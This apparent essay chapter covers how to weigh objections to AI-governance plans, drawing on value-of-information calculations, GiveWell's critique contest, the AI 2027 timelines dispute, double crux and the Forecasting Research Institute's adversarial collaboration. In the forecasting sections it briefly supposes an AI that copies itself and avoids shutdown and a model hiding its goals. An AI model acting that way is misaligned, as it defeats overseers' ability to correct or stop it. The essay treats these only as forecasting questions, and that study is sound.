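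When readers put this to him, Hanson answers that everyone should keep such considerations in mind, but that once you know about them, they add no information about a particular proposal. This is right as a warning against counting the same consideration twice. If you already give a plan a 70% chance of failing because most plans fail, a critic's reminder that most plans fail shouldn't change your estimate.

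You can discount an objection that fits any plan only if your estimate already accounts for it. The author of a plan has usually spent months imagining how it might succeed, and may have estimated its chances without asking how similar plans turned out. Someone who reminds her to ask is being useful, even if they would say the same to the next author.

The right starting number is also less clear than it looks. A commenter on the LessWrong list points out that an appeal to past cases can support almost anything, depending on which cases you choose. An AI treaty could be compared to other arms control treaties, to environmental agreements, or to attempts to restrict a profitable technology, and these may have quite different records of success. A critic who gives a failure rate should say which group of cases it comes from, so that you can argue about whether the plan belongs in that group.

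A high failure rate might be a reason to do less in general and to prefer small, reversible changes. Hirst mentions a version of this in a footnote: any change may need special justification, because its effects are uncertain and could be worse than what it replaces. This can matter a great deal when choosing between a plan and the default, even if it doesn't help when choosing between two plans. But it assumes that we know the default and can return to it. If companies would otherwise build superintelligence within a few years, the default is also an enormous change with uncertain effects, and probably an irreversible one. The rule that large changes usually go wrong then applies to both options, and you have to ask which change is larger.

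Hanson's answer fails when some plans are more exposed to a general problem than others. "Any step of a plan can fail" is true of every plan. But if each step has a 90% chance of working, independently of the rest, a plan that needs three steps works 73% of the time and a plan that needs ten works 35% of the time. The objection fits both plans but is much stronger against the ten-step plan. Real steps aren't independent, and a good plan has ways to carry on when one fails, so you can't just count steps. Hanson's own list allows for this, because two of his useful objections are that a proposal is unusually fragile and that it is unusually likely to have been tried before.

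Hirst thinks the "dollar in the street" attack ("if this were worthwhile, they'd be doing it already") is stronger against a proposal that private actors should do something than against one aimed at a regulator, because we have better reason to expect people to act in their own interest than to expect regulators to do everything that would serve their official goals. So it is a better objection to a plan in which AI companies volunteer to slow down because it would benefit them than to a plan in which Congress makes them. It may still not be a very good objection to the voluntary plan, because, as Hirst points out, private actors can fail to do something that would benefit all of them if it only works when they act together. A company that would slow down if its rivals did may keep racing because they haven't.

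## Would the objection change what anyone should do?

An objection is decisive if, assuming it's true, it would change which of the available options ranks first. Checking this usually takes a few minutes, while establishing whether the objection is true may take weeks.

Suppose a plan has a 0.40 chance of success if the objections to it are false, and the default has a 0.25 chance. These numbers are made up, and success means getting through the development of superintelligence without a catastrophe. You think Objection 1 has a 0.3 chance of being true, and if true, it would lower the plan's chance of success to 0.30. Objection 2 has only a 0.1 chance of being true, but if true, it would lower the plan's chance to 0.05.

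If Objection 1 is true, the plan still beats the default by 0.30 to 0.25, so you should still choose it. If Objection 2 is true, the default wins by 0.25 to 0.05. Only Objection 2 is decisive, although it's much less likely to be true. (It's also a crux for anyone who favours the plan, since they would change their conclusion if they came to believe it.)

People arguing about the plan may well spend most of their time on Objection 1, because it sounds more plausible. But even if its supporters prove it, the planners should lower their estimate to 0.30 and would still be right to carry on.

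Rough numbers are good enough for this. The plan leads by 0.15, so you only have to judge whether an objection would reduce that lead by more than 0.15. If you aren't sure of the lead either, any objection that would reduce it by around 0.15 may be decisive.

### What checking is worth

The value of information is how much better you expect to choose after learning whether a claim is true. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the theory in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Claude Shannon's earlier measure of the amount of information in a message depended only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if you were as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, Shannon's measure would assign the same amount of information to both pieces of news. Howard wanted to measure what the news was worth to the person making a decision.

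The value of learning a fact *x* before choosing is

V = E[ maxₐ U(a, x) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, x) ]

Here *a* is an option, U(a, x) is how good the outcome is if you choose *a* and the fact is *x*, and E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, you learn the fact and then pick the best option. In the second, you pick the option that is best on average, without learning the fact.

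If you choose without checking Objection 2, the plan's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365, which beats the default's 0.25, so you adopt the plan. If you check first, you adopt the plan if the objection is false and keep the default if it's true, which gives a chance of success of 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.385. Checking therefore raises the chance of success by 0.02. You can get this more quickly by multiplying the chance that the objection is true by what you'd gain from switching to the default: 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.02.

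For Objection 1, you adopt the plan whatever you find. Both terms are 0.37, and checking is worth nothing.

Checking Objection 2 is worth more the more likely you think it is, up to a probability of about 0.43, where the plan and the default are equally good and checking is worth nearly 0.09. Above that, the default is better unless you learn that the objection is false. At 0.9, checking is worth only 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.015, because you would probably find that the objection is true and keep the default anyway.

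All this assumes the check gives the right answer. Suppose you hire an analyst who would call Objection 2 true 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If she says it's true, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.47, and the plan's chance of success drops to about 0.235, just below the default. Her work is worth 0.0025, an eighth of what a perfect check would be worth. If her false alarm rate were 20%, adopting the plan would be the better choice whatever she said, so her work would be worth nothing. This seems like a serious problem for AI strategy, where most checks consist of somebody thinking hard about what a government would do.

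### Small objections that add up

Now suppose three more objections would each lower the plan's figure by 0.06 if true. If one is true, the figure falls to 0.34, still comfortably above the default. If two are true, it falls to 0.28. If all three are true, it falls to 0.22, and the default becomes the better choice.

If you test these objections one at a time, you'll dismiss all three. The plan's author can correctly answer each with "even if that's true, the plan is still better", even though the three together make the plan worse. You can avoid this mistake by adding up how much worse each objection would make the plan and comparing the total with its original advantage.

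The three also have to be checked as a group. Suppose each independently has an even chance of being true. Checking only one or two is worth nothing, because no result would make the default the better choice. Checking all three is worth about 0.004, because there's a one in eight chance that all are true, and you'd then gain 0.03 by switching. You can stop as soon as one turns out to be false, so you'd need fewer than two checks on average.

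The effects of objections don't always add up this simply. If each objection cut the plan's remaining chance of success by 15%, all three together would reduce it to 0.246, almost the same as the default. Two objections may also describe the same failure. For example, if inspectors never get into the country, faulty equipment hardly lowers the plan's chance any further.

### What to look into first

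With a limited number of hours, you should start with the objection where checking is worth the most per hour. Checking Objection 2 is worth 0.02, so if it takes 40 hours, you get 0.0005 per hour. Another objection has a 0.05 chance of being true and would cut the plan to 0.15, so checking it is worth 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. That's a quarter as much, but if it takes two hours, you get 0.0025 per hour. Checking four objections like that would take eight hours and be worth almost as much as the 40 hours on Objection 2.

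The order in which you check objections matters because you may have to stop early. If you start with Objection 2 and somebody needs a decision after 20 hours, you will have learnt nothing, when you could have checked several of the quick objections in that time.

A fixed deadline can reverse the order of the checks. If you have exactly 40 hours before a vote, doing a two-hour check first leaves too little time to finish checking Objection 2, which is worth more. The best choice is then the set of checks that fits in the available time and has the highest total value.

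You also need to know when to stop checking objections, which depends on how much success is worth. If the plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe with superintelligence, raising its chance of success by two percentage points is worth far more than 40 hours of almost anyone's time. Almost any objection that could change the choice is therefore worth checking, but competent people and time before the decision are limited.

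### Comparing the plan with something nobody can choose

Re-ranking options only works if the options are real. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz described the "nirvana approach", in which people "seek to discover discrepancies between the ideal and the real" and conclude from any discrepancy that the real arrangement is inefficient. He wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other.

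The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it's risky, so the government or some other body that doesn't seek profits should finance it. Demsetz, another economist, replied that examining only the firms can't show whether the government would do better. He called this mistake "the grass is always greener" fallacy.

Demsetz found two more fallacies in Arrow's argument. Arrow had noticed that the market lacked certain contracts for shifting risk, and Demsetz answered that selling them might cost more than they were worth. He called ignoring that cost the "free lunch" fallacy. Arrow had also noted that insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care. Demsetz thought this reduced care was a cost like any other, and that treating it as a defect of the market assumed that "people could be different".

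In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) finds all three fallacies in proposals to regulate AI. Showing that an AI system makes mistakes doesn't show that a human supervisor would make fewer. Someone who wants to license AI companies because they chase profits still has to explain why officials, who know less about the technology and react more slowly, would do better. Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is a Chinese rule that forbids so many outputs that chatbots will refuse users' harmless requests. People also demand that AI systems explain their decisions more fully than any human can.

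Zhang is writing about people who propose rules, but their critics make the same mistakes. A critic who objects that "inspectors wouldn't find every hidden chip" is comparing the treaty with one under which inspectors would find them all. In the numerical example, a critic could prove that the plan fails 60% of the time, which sounds terrible, but the default fails 75% of the time.

Zhang's own account of the default is less convincing. He wants policymakers to compare a world with AI to the real world, where people live well despite many risks. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives careless or biased answers, since people do that too, but nobody has experience of living well alongside superintelligence. Zhang also claims that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer without being told to. That claim about the default needs as much support as a claim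 about the plan. He says market pressure works best when users can see the improvement, but customers can't easily see whether a model is hiding its goals.

### Patches, amounts and dates

The example so far has only two options. A patch adds a third, which can make an objection worth checking even if the objection would never make you prefer the default.

It's often better to fix a possible flaw in a plan than to investigate whether the flaw is real. Suppose the plan relies on companies reporting their large training runs, and Objection 1 is that many will report too late. The drafters could add fines for late reporting. If the objection is true, fines raise the plan's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.37. If it is false, they lower it from 0.40 to 0.39, because they cause some needless quarrels. Given a 0.3 probability that the objection is true, the plan has a 0.384 chance of success with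 fines and 0.37 without, so adding them is the better choice. Checking first whether companies would report late would raise the chance of success by only another 0.007, by letting the drafters leave the fines out if they weren't needed.

This depends on the patch doing little harm when it isn't needed. If the fines cut the plan's chance to 0.37 even then, checking the objection would be worth 0.021, slightly more than checking Objection 2. It would then be among the first objections to look into, even though you could ignore it when the only options were "plan" and "default".

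Patches can add up too. Five patches that each reduce the plan's lead over the default by 0.03 eliminate the whole lead. A patch removes an objection only if somebody would adopt it, so an author who answers every criticism with "we could fix that" should describe the plan with all the fixes included.

Some objections should change the size of a plan but not whether it goes ahead. A foundation that meant to give a campaign $10 million might read a sound objection and give $8 million. When the choice is an amount, nearly every true objection should change it a little, and so is decisive in a trivial sense. You then have to ask how much better the new amount is. Usually it is not much better, because small changes near the best amount make little difference. An error half as large typically does about a quarter of the damage. It is worth correcting the amount if you already know the objection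 is true, but rarely worth spending a month to find out.

Objections about timing can look just as minor. If the monitoring equipment will be ready a year late, the governments can start the plan a year later. That's a small change if superintelligence is twenty years away, but if it's one year away, the delay amounts to cancelling the plan.

### GiveWell's prize for objections

GiveWell is a nonprofit that estimates how much good charities do per dollar and recommends the best ones to donors. In 2022 it offered prizes for criticism of those estimates. GiveWell wrote in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) that an excellent entry might change how it allocated millions of dollars.

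To qualify, an entry had to propose a change that could materially alter GiveWell's bottom line. That's close to the re-ranking test but easier to pass, since an estimate can change a lot without changing the charities' ranking.

GiveWell (2022) announced the winners in December. Of the 49 entries that met the requirements, two won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each and the other 39 got $500 each. GiveWell gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose earlier criticism had helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

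Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for suggesting several corrections to GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell didn't accept them all, but expected its estimate for one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, to change by roughly 5–10%.

Noah Haber won the other for an objection to how GiveWell handles uncertainty. If you fund the programmes with the highest estimates, you'll tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high, and the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to be much too high. The objection looks generic, since it applies to anybody who ranks things by estimated value, but it can change the ranking because it counts more heavily against uncertain programmes than against well-studied ones. GiveWell had known about the problem for years without fully addressing it and couldn't yet say how it would affect any particular programme. GiveWell kept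 working on the problem, and the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists a later post on how it planned to approach uncertainty in its models.

GiveWell expected the entries to shift some money between programmes but probably not to change which charities it recommended. The 49 thoughtful objections therefore mattered mainly for deciding how much to give each charity.

The Happier Lives Institute's criticism shows how much an objection of that kind can be worth. GiveWell had treated the long-term benefits of deworming children as constant, but the institute's researchers argued that they fade over time. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10–30%, and thought the correction would have influenced $2–8 million of funding. It awarded $20,000 for the criticism, which is 1% of $2 million. If the criticism moved $2 million to programmes that did even 2% more good with it,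 it was worth more than GiveWell paid, not counting the time staff spent assessing it.

GiveWell also had to decide what to check first. One researcher read all the entries, divided them into 100 suggestions, and recorded whether each deserved more work and how urgently. Some suggestions described things GiveWell was already doing but had explained badly. Another pointed to a probable calculation error that made little difference to the result, and GiveWell promised to correct it if it confirmed the mistake. An entry about iron fortification in India led to new research, even though GiveWell expected its view not to change much. Such research can be worth the time if there is enough chance of a large change.

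### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI companies build superintelligence by the end of 2027. It came with a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) argued at length that the model was badly built and that nobody should base life decisions on it.

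Much of the criticism was about one curve. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by the time a human would need for them. In one version of the model, that length doubles in 4.5 months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the model predicts that AI will complete tasks of infinite length in less than four years, however short the tasks it can do today. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite task length and the other a few months.

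In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism. It admitted to a bug in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research, and agreed that it had combined parts of the model badly. It had already conceded that a graph it had publicised didn't represent the model's typical forecasts, and dropped one of its arguments for the accelerating curve. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. But it stood by the curve and decided that the curve should have had more weight than the original 45%.

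Fixing the bug moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and a few of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. Those dates are for the version titotal had mainly criticised, with estimates from Eli Lifland, who built much of the model. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly move the authors' overall median, but later edited his reply to say that it plausibly would.

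The forecasters don't simply adopt the model's output, so their own forecasts moved differently. Lifland's median date for AGI, defined here as AI that outperforms top human experts at practically every cognitive task, was 2031 in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that he moved it to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections, and to 2035 in November, after early results from a new model. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to 2030 over the same months. titotal's objections don't account for all of this change, and some of it has since reversed. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines.

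Two years is a large correction to a forecast. The remaining dispute is about whether it should have changed what anyone did.

titotal thinks that such models are too weak to act on, and advises people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project answers that people have to act on some view about dates anyway. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. If she thinks there's a 10% chance that AGI arrives while she's studying, she should probably still go. If she refuses to think about AGI at all, she is in effect assuming that it's far away. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland still accepts some of titotal's technical points and rejects nearly all the arguments about the value of the exercise.

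Re-ranking gives a more precise answer than either side does. Suppose a student relies on the model and would skip law school if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 40%. The corrections lowered the model's figure from 55% to 30%, so they should have changed her mind. A student with a 20% threshold should still skip law school, and one with a 60% threshold should still go. The errors titotal found were decisive only for people whose threshold lay between 30% and 55%.

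Many policies have a much lower threshold. If a 10% chance of superhuman coders within three years is enough to justify emergency planning, neither figure changes that decision. One commenter on titotal's critique claims more broadly that none of the policy concerns in *AI 2027* would change much whether AI research becomes autonomous in 2026 or 2033. That's too strong, because a treaty that takes five years to negotiate is useless if the date is 2026 but may be the best option if it's 2033.

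*The practical value of flawed models*, an essay by someone who works on AI governance, describes how the best career choice can depend on how soon AGI arrives. If it's a few years away, someone who wants to influence policy should perhaps go into state government or ally with the current administration at once. If it's thirty years away, they might do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases, so there may be no good plan that is robust to extreme uncertainty. For everyone else, the essay argues that saving less or putting off having children for a few years is a reasonable hedge. That seems right about savings, but too relaxed about children, since some people who wait won't get another chance.

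One way to make titotal's advice more exact comes from a commenter on the LessWrong version of the reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, who suggests that people who won't act on shaky probabilities really want to consider every probability they can't rule out and pick the option with the best worst case. In the numerical example, suppose you know only that Objection 2's probability is between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 the plan's chance of success is 0.225, below the default's 0.25, so under this rule you should choose the default. But that treats the default's 0.25 as certain. If your estimate of the default is just as shaky, its worst case may be lower than the plan's. The commenter admits nobody has properly justified the rule, and still thinks building a model is better than not building one.

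### Who is deciding?

Re-ranking is difficult mainly because the options depend on who is choosing. The numerical example fits a legislator who can vote for the plan or leave the default in place, and Objection 1 does not change which she should choose.

A foundation can't adopt the plan, but it can fund a campaign for it. Suppose it could instead fund a campaign for another policy that isn't before the legislature yet, is equally likely to pass and would have a 0.33 chance of success. If Objection 1 is true, the plan has only a 0.30 chance, and the foundation should switch to the other policy. Objection 1 is therefore decisive for the foundation, even though the legislator could ignore it.

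An AI laboratory might have to decide whether to start building the systems it would need to comply. That depends mostly on whether the plan will become law. Objection 2, which should change the legislator's vote, may make no difference to the laboratory, because it has to comply with a useless law too. (If the objection persuades enough legislators, of course, there won't be a law.)

They also differ in how much their choice affects the outcome. Checking Objection 2 is worth 0.02 to someone who can adopt the plan alone. If the foundation's money raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point, the same check is worth about a hundredth of that to the foundation, or 0.0002. The foundation might reasonably skip it. But if it publishes the result, every legislator and other funder can use it, so the check may be worth doing for the group even if it isn't worth any one organisation's time.

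A critic who writes for the public usually doesn't know which of these people is reading. Someone sorting objections for all three has to apply the test separately for each, because an objection that wouldn't change the legislator's choice may still rank near the top for the foundation.

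## How do you find the claim on which a disagreement turns?

Suppose a senator says he opposes a treaty on AI chips because China would cheat. An engineer spends two years building monitoring equipment that nobody can fool. The senator agrees that it works but still votes no, because he doesn't want foreign inspectors in American data centres.

The engineer answered a real objection, and the equipment may win over other senators. But cheating wasn't this senator's *crux*. A claim is a crux for your view if changing your mind about the claim would change your mind about the view. LessWrong gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it, the other doesn't, and either would switch sides if they learned they were wrong about the crocodiles. The claim that the lake has crocodiles is therefore a *double crux*, a crux for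 both of them.

### True rejections

*Is That Your True Rejection?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes people who said they dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He doubted that a PhD would help, because they would then tell him to come back with tenure at a major university, and people don't believe strange claims from Harvard professors either. He suspected that they dismissed the ideas at once because the ideas sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and came up with the missing degree when someone asked them why.

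His other example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. Critics asked for technical details or told him to get a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and got the PhD, but as far as Yudkowsky ever heard, the same critics didn't change their minds. (Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have asked them.)

Yudkowsky defines a person's true rejection as whatever originally caused them to reject an idea. The EA Forum's *Crux* defines it as the person's crux for rejecting a view. These can differ, since someone may dismiss a plan because it sounds silly and find a good reason a week later. The second definition is more useful for deciding which objection to answer, because it's about what would change the critic's mind now.

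You can test for it with one question. Before spending two years building the equipment, the engineer could have asked the senator, "If inspectors could find every hidden chip, would you vote for the treaty?" The senator might not have known, or might not have said, but asking would have taken only ten seconds.

If the critic says no, he may still be sincere, because he may have two objections that are each sufficient. In the example from the last section, the plan had a 0.40 chance of success and the default had 0.25. Suppose a critic believes two claims, either of which alone would lower the plan's chance to 0.20. If you refute one, he should still reject the plan because of the other. Neither claim is a crux for him, but both are decisive, because someone who believed only one of them should also reject the plan.

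Supporters of a proposal tend to have more cruxes than its opponents. If a treaty needs both working equipment and a willing China, each is a crux for anyone who supports it.

### Ruth and Karl try double crux

People arguing to win have a reason to hide their cruxes, since revealing them shows opponents where to attack. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter from the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), describes how someone might hide the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points. CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a five-step procedure for people who would rather find out who is right.

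The first step is to find a disagreement. For example, Ruth thinks governments should regulate AI much more tightly, and Karl thinks they already interfere too much.

The second step is to make the disagreement concrete, preferably by discussing an action. Ruth and Karl pick a possible rule requiring AI companies to give outside evaluators thirty days to test each leading model before release. Ruth would vote for it and Karl against it.

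The third step is to look for cruxes.

"It would hold up every release by a month," says Karl.

"Suppose the tests took one afternoon," says Ruth. "Would you vote for it then?"

Karl thinks about it. "No. The company has already tested the model. The outsiders would just find the same problems again."

So the delay wasn't his crux. Ruth asks what he would do if, in say one model in ten, the outsiders found dangerous flaws that the company had missed.

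"Then I'd vote for it, and I'd put up with the month. But I doubt they'd find one in fifty. What would you do if I were right?"

Ruth is about to say that the tests would also help the public trust AI, but realises she wouldn't support the rule for that reason alone. "I'd drop the rule and ask for inspectors in the data centres instead," she says.

They seem to have a double crux. The fourth step, which Sabien calls resonating, is to imagine learning the answer and notice any reluctance to act on it.

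"It's next year," says Ruth, "and the evaluators have found dangerous flaws in two models out of ten. Are you voting for the rule?"

Karl hesitates. "What did the companies do about the flaws?"

"Does it matter?"

"If they released the models anyway, all we did was pay for a report."

Ruth agrees, so they amend their position. They now agree that Congress should pass the rule if, in at least one model in ten, outside evaluators would find dangerous flaws that the company had missed, and if the companies would fix those flaws before release. Otherwise, Congress shouldn't pass it. The fifth step is to repeat the process, so they start again with whether companies would fix the flaws.

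They still disagree about the rule, but they have achieved Sabien's aim, which is for both people to accept the same if-then statements. They can now look up what outside evaluators have found, which is much easier than settling whether governments interfere too much.

The example of Ruth and Karl works partly because they are fictional. Sabien warns that a promising double crux often needs another round or several, and that nobody has formally studied the technique. A commenter on the chapter found another problem when he tried the technique with friends. They were discussing something like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, and none of them knew any medicine. They kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should have been reading a book about surgery.

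### Do considered views have cruxes?

Double crux is a technique for finding a claim on which both people's views depend. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that there usually isn't one. He thinks that when reasonable people disagree about a difficult subject, each view usually rests on many partial reasons. If someone refuted his favourite argument against the existence of God, he would become a little less sceptical, but he would still have his other arguments. Few of his beliefs would reverse if he changed his mind about one claim, and it's much rarer for the person he's arguing with to have the same crux.

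A claim may be a crux for one person in a disagreement but not for the other. Lewis had a bet with another researcher, Carl Shulman, about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind if he lost, but thought that Shulman might still view the institute favourably for other reasons if Shulman lost.

Lewis also proposed a way to check whether a belief depends on several cruxes. If it does, you can't be more confident in the belief than in the crux you're least sure of. With three independent cruxes that you think are each 80% likely, you can be at most about 51% confident in the belief, since 0.8³ = 0.512. If each reason only adds support, you can be more confident in your conclusion than in any one reason. Lewis offered to bet that, among people who know the technique, more than a quarter of the beliefs they report would be held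 with more confidence than their reported cruxes allow.

This is a good argument about beliefs, but a choice can depend on a claim you think is probably false. You would cancel your fire insurance if you knew that your house wouldn't burn down this year, so the fire is a crux for buying the insurance, even if you think its chance is less than 1%. Similarly, someone may support a slowdown only because she thinks there's a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2032. Plans also have indispensable steps, unlike most opinions about God. So cruxes should be more common in arguments about AI strategy than in the arguments Lewis has in mind.

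In a similar reply, the CFAR instructor who had worked most on the technique that year said he thought it worked best when two people with similar goals disagreed about what to do. In one conversation he described, the two sides disagreed about open borders, and one was surprised to learn that the other expected the policy to increase immigration very little. They settled that question with statistics and a rough estimate.

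He agreed with much of the essay, though. Double crux is hard to use, and most of the complete successes he could remember were between CFAR staff. He thought most of its value came from habits people can use in ordinary conversations, such as making a claim concrete or asking what would change their own mind. He also said that people can make progress with only one person's crux.

Lewis had already argued that if the benefits come from the good habits, double crux adds only jargon. He recommends what he has seen good philosophers do, which is to each offer the considerations that move them most, start with those most likely to change someone's confidence, and go on to the next when one stops being productive. This is close to checking objections in order of value per hour, and it works whether or not a crux exists.

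The evidence doesn't settle which approach is better. About half the participants in CFAR's data found a double crux, but the people who collected the data also taught the technique. Lewis's evidence for the philosophers' approach is that he knows some excellent philosophers. In *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, a supporter noted that the technique hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR, perhaps because it's hard to learn without someone to explain it. Asking "would you support the plan if I fixed that?" requires no training and is probably the part most worth keeping.

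### Ngo and Pace on AI policy work

Richard Ngo and Ben Pace tried double crux in front of an audience in Berkeley, on the question of how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace was pessimistic. Ngo writes in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* that they didn't come anywhere near a double crux at the event. They found some more general cruxes in later discussions.

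Pace thought that a few projects do almost all the good, that people should therefore try unusual strategies with a small chance of enormous success, and that AI policy is a bad place to find such successes or learn to look for them. Ngo disagreed with all three claims to some extent. He thought that successful people often have less impact than it seems, because someone else would have done the same thing. He gave the example that MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook hadn't. He also thought that governments were behind many of the largest successes of the past half-century, including the eradication of smallpox, and that they will want advice when AI causes a crisis.

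The disagreement that seems most useful comes near the end of Ngo's essay. Ngo expected researchers to find a technical solution to AI safety, but thought there was maybe a 50% chance that people would apply it carefully. Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but that people would probably apply it well if they had one.

To see why this matters, suppose Ngo gives a solution an 80% chance and careful application 50%, while Pace gives them 20% and 90%. Only Ngo's 50% comes from the essay; the other numbers are illustrative. Success needs both, so Ngo's chance of success is 40% and Pace's is 18%. If policy work makes careful application ten percentage points more likely, it adds eight points to Ngo's figure but only two to Pace's. If technical work makes a solution ten points more likely, it adds five points to Ngo's figure and nine to Pace's. Each is right to prefer his own kind of work, given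 what he believes, and they could have argued about MySpace for a long time without discovering this.

Ngo also wrote that information technology had done little for productivity. A commenter replied that many economists credit it with much of the growth in American productivity from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, but said this probably didn't matter much to the larger disagreement. The objection was sound and Ngo retracted the claim, but this barely weakened his position. He said the claim hadn't been a great way to make his point anyway.

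Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of Ngo's essay, suggested a simpler crux, which is that Pace might have been more pessimistic than Ngo. In the commenter's view, humanity should avoid risky strategies if it's on course to survive and try them if it's on course to fail, like a football team that is losing with five minutes left. Someone answered that raising the chance of survival is good whatever the current chance is. That's true, but the current chance can still affect how much risk is worth taking.

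The essay is one side's account, and Ngo says he spent many more words on his own arguments than on Pace's. Pace edited the essay and agreed that its wording of the cruxes was broadly accurate.

### Measuring a crux

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. To find out why, in April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

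Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and two experts. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

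At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

The participants also proposed cruxes, which in this project were questions that events would answer, usually by 2030. The researchers scored each question by how far its answer should move a person's forecast and how far it should close the gap between the camps. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the question is whether, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

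| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if yes | 22% | 0.75% |
| Risk of catastrophe if no | 18% | 0.05% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by the chance of each answer. Either answer would move the concerned participant by two percentage points. The gap is now 19.88 points. It would grow to 21.25 if the answer were yes and shrink to 17.95 if it were no. If the true chance of a yes is 30%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 18.94 points, about 5% smaller than now.

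The expected gap shrinks here because the two people disagree about the answer. If they both gave a yes the same probability, each would expect both forecasts to stay the same on average. Each would therefore expect the gap to stay the same too, unless an answer could leave the sceptic more worried than the concerned participant. This is why Sabien tells people to look for a claim that they also disagree about.

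The invented question gives a result close to the real one. The institute expected one of its best questions to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be less worried if years passed without one.

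Most of the highest-ranked questions mattered to only one camp. The concerned group's were about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Common topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, ranked low. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, although people often argue about this.

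They disagreed about what happens afterwards, and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter disputes part of this, because the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. The researchers also point out that it would be surprising to find a question expected to close most of a large gap, since people who knew of one would probably disagree less already.

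These are the views of 22 people in spring 2023, and some have probably changed since. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, covers the subject in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025), and its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Adversarial collaboration seems to work somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But they were describing themselves and their opponents from memory, while the institute compared forecasts.

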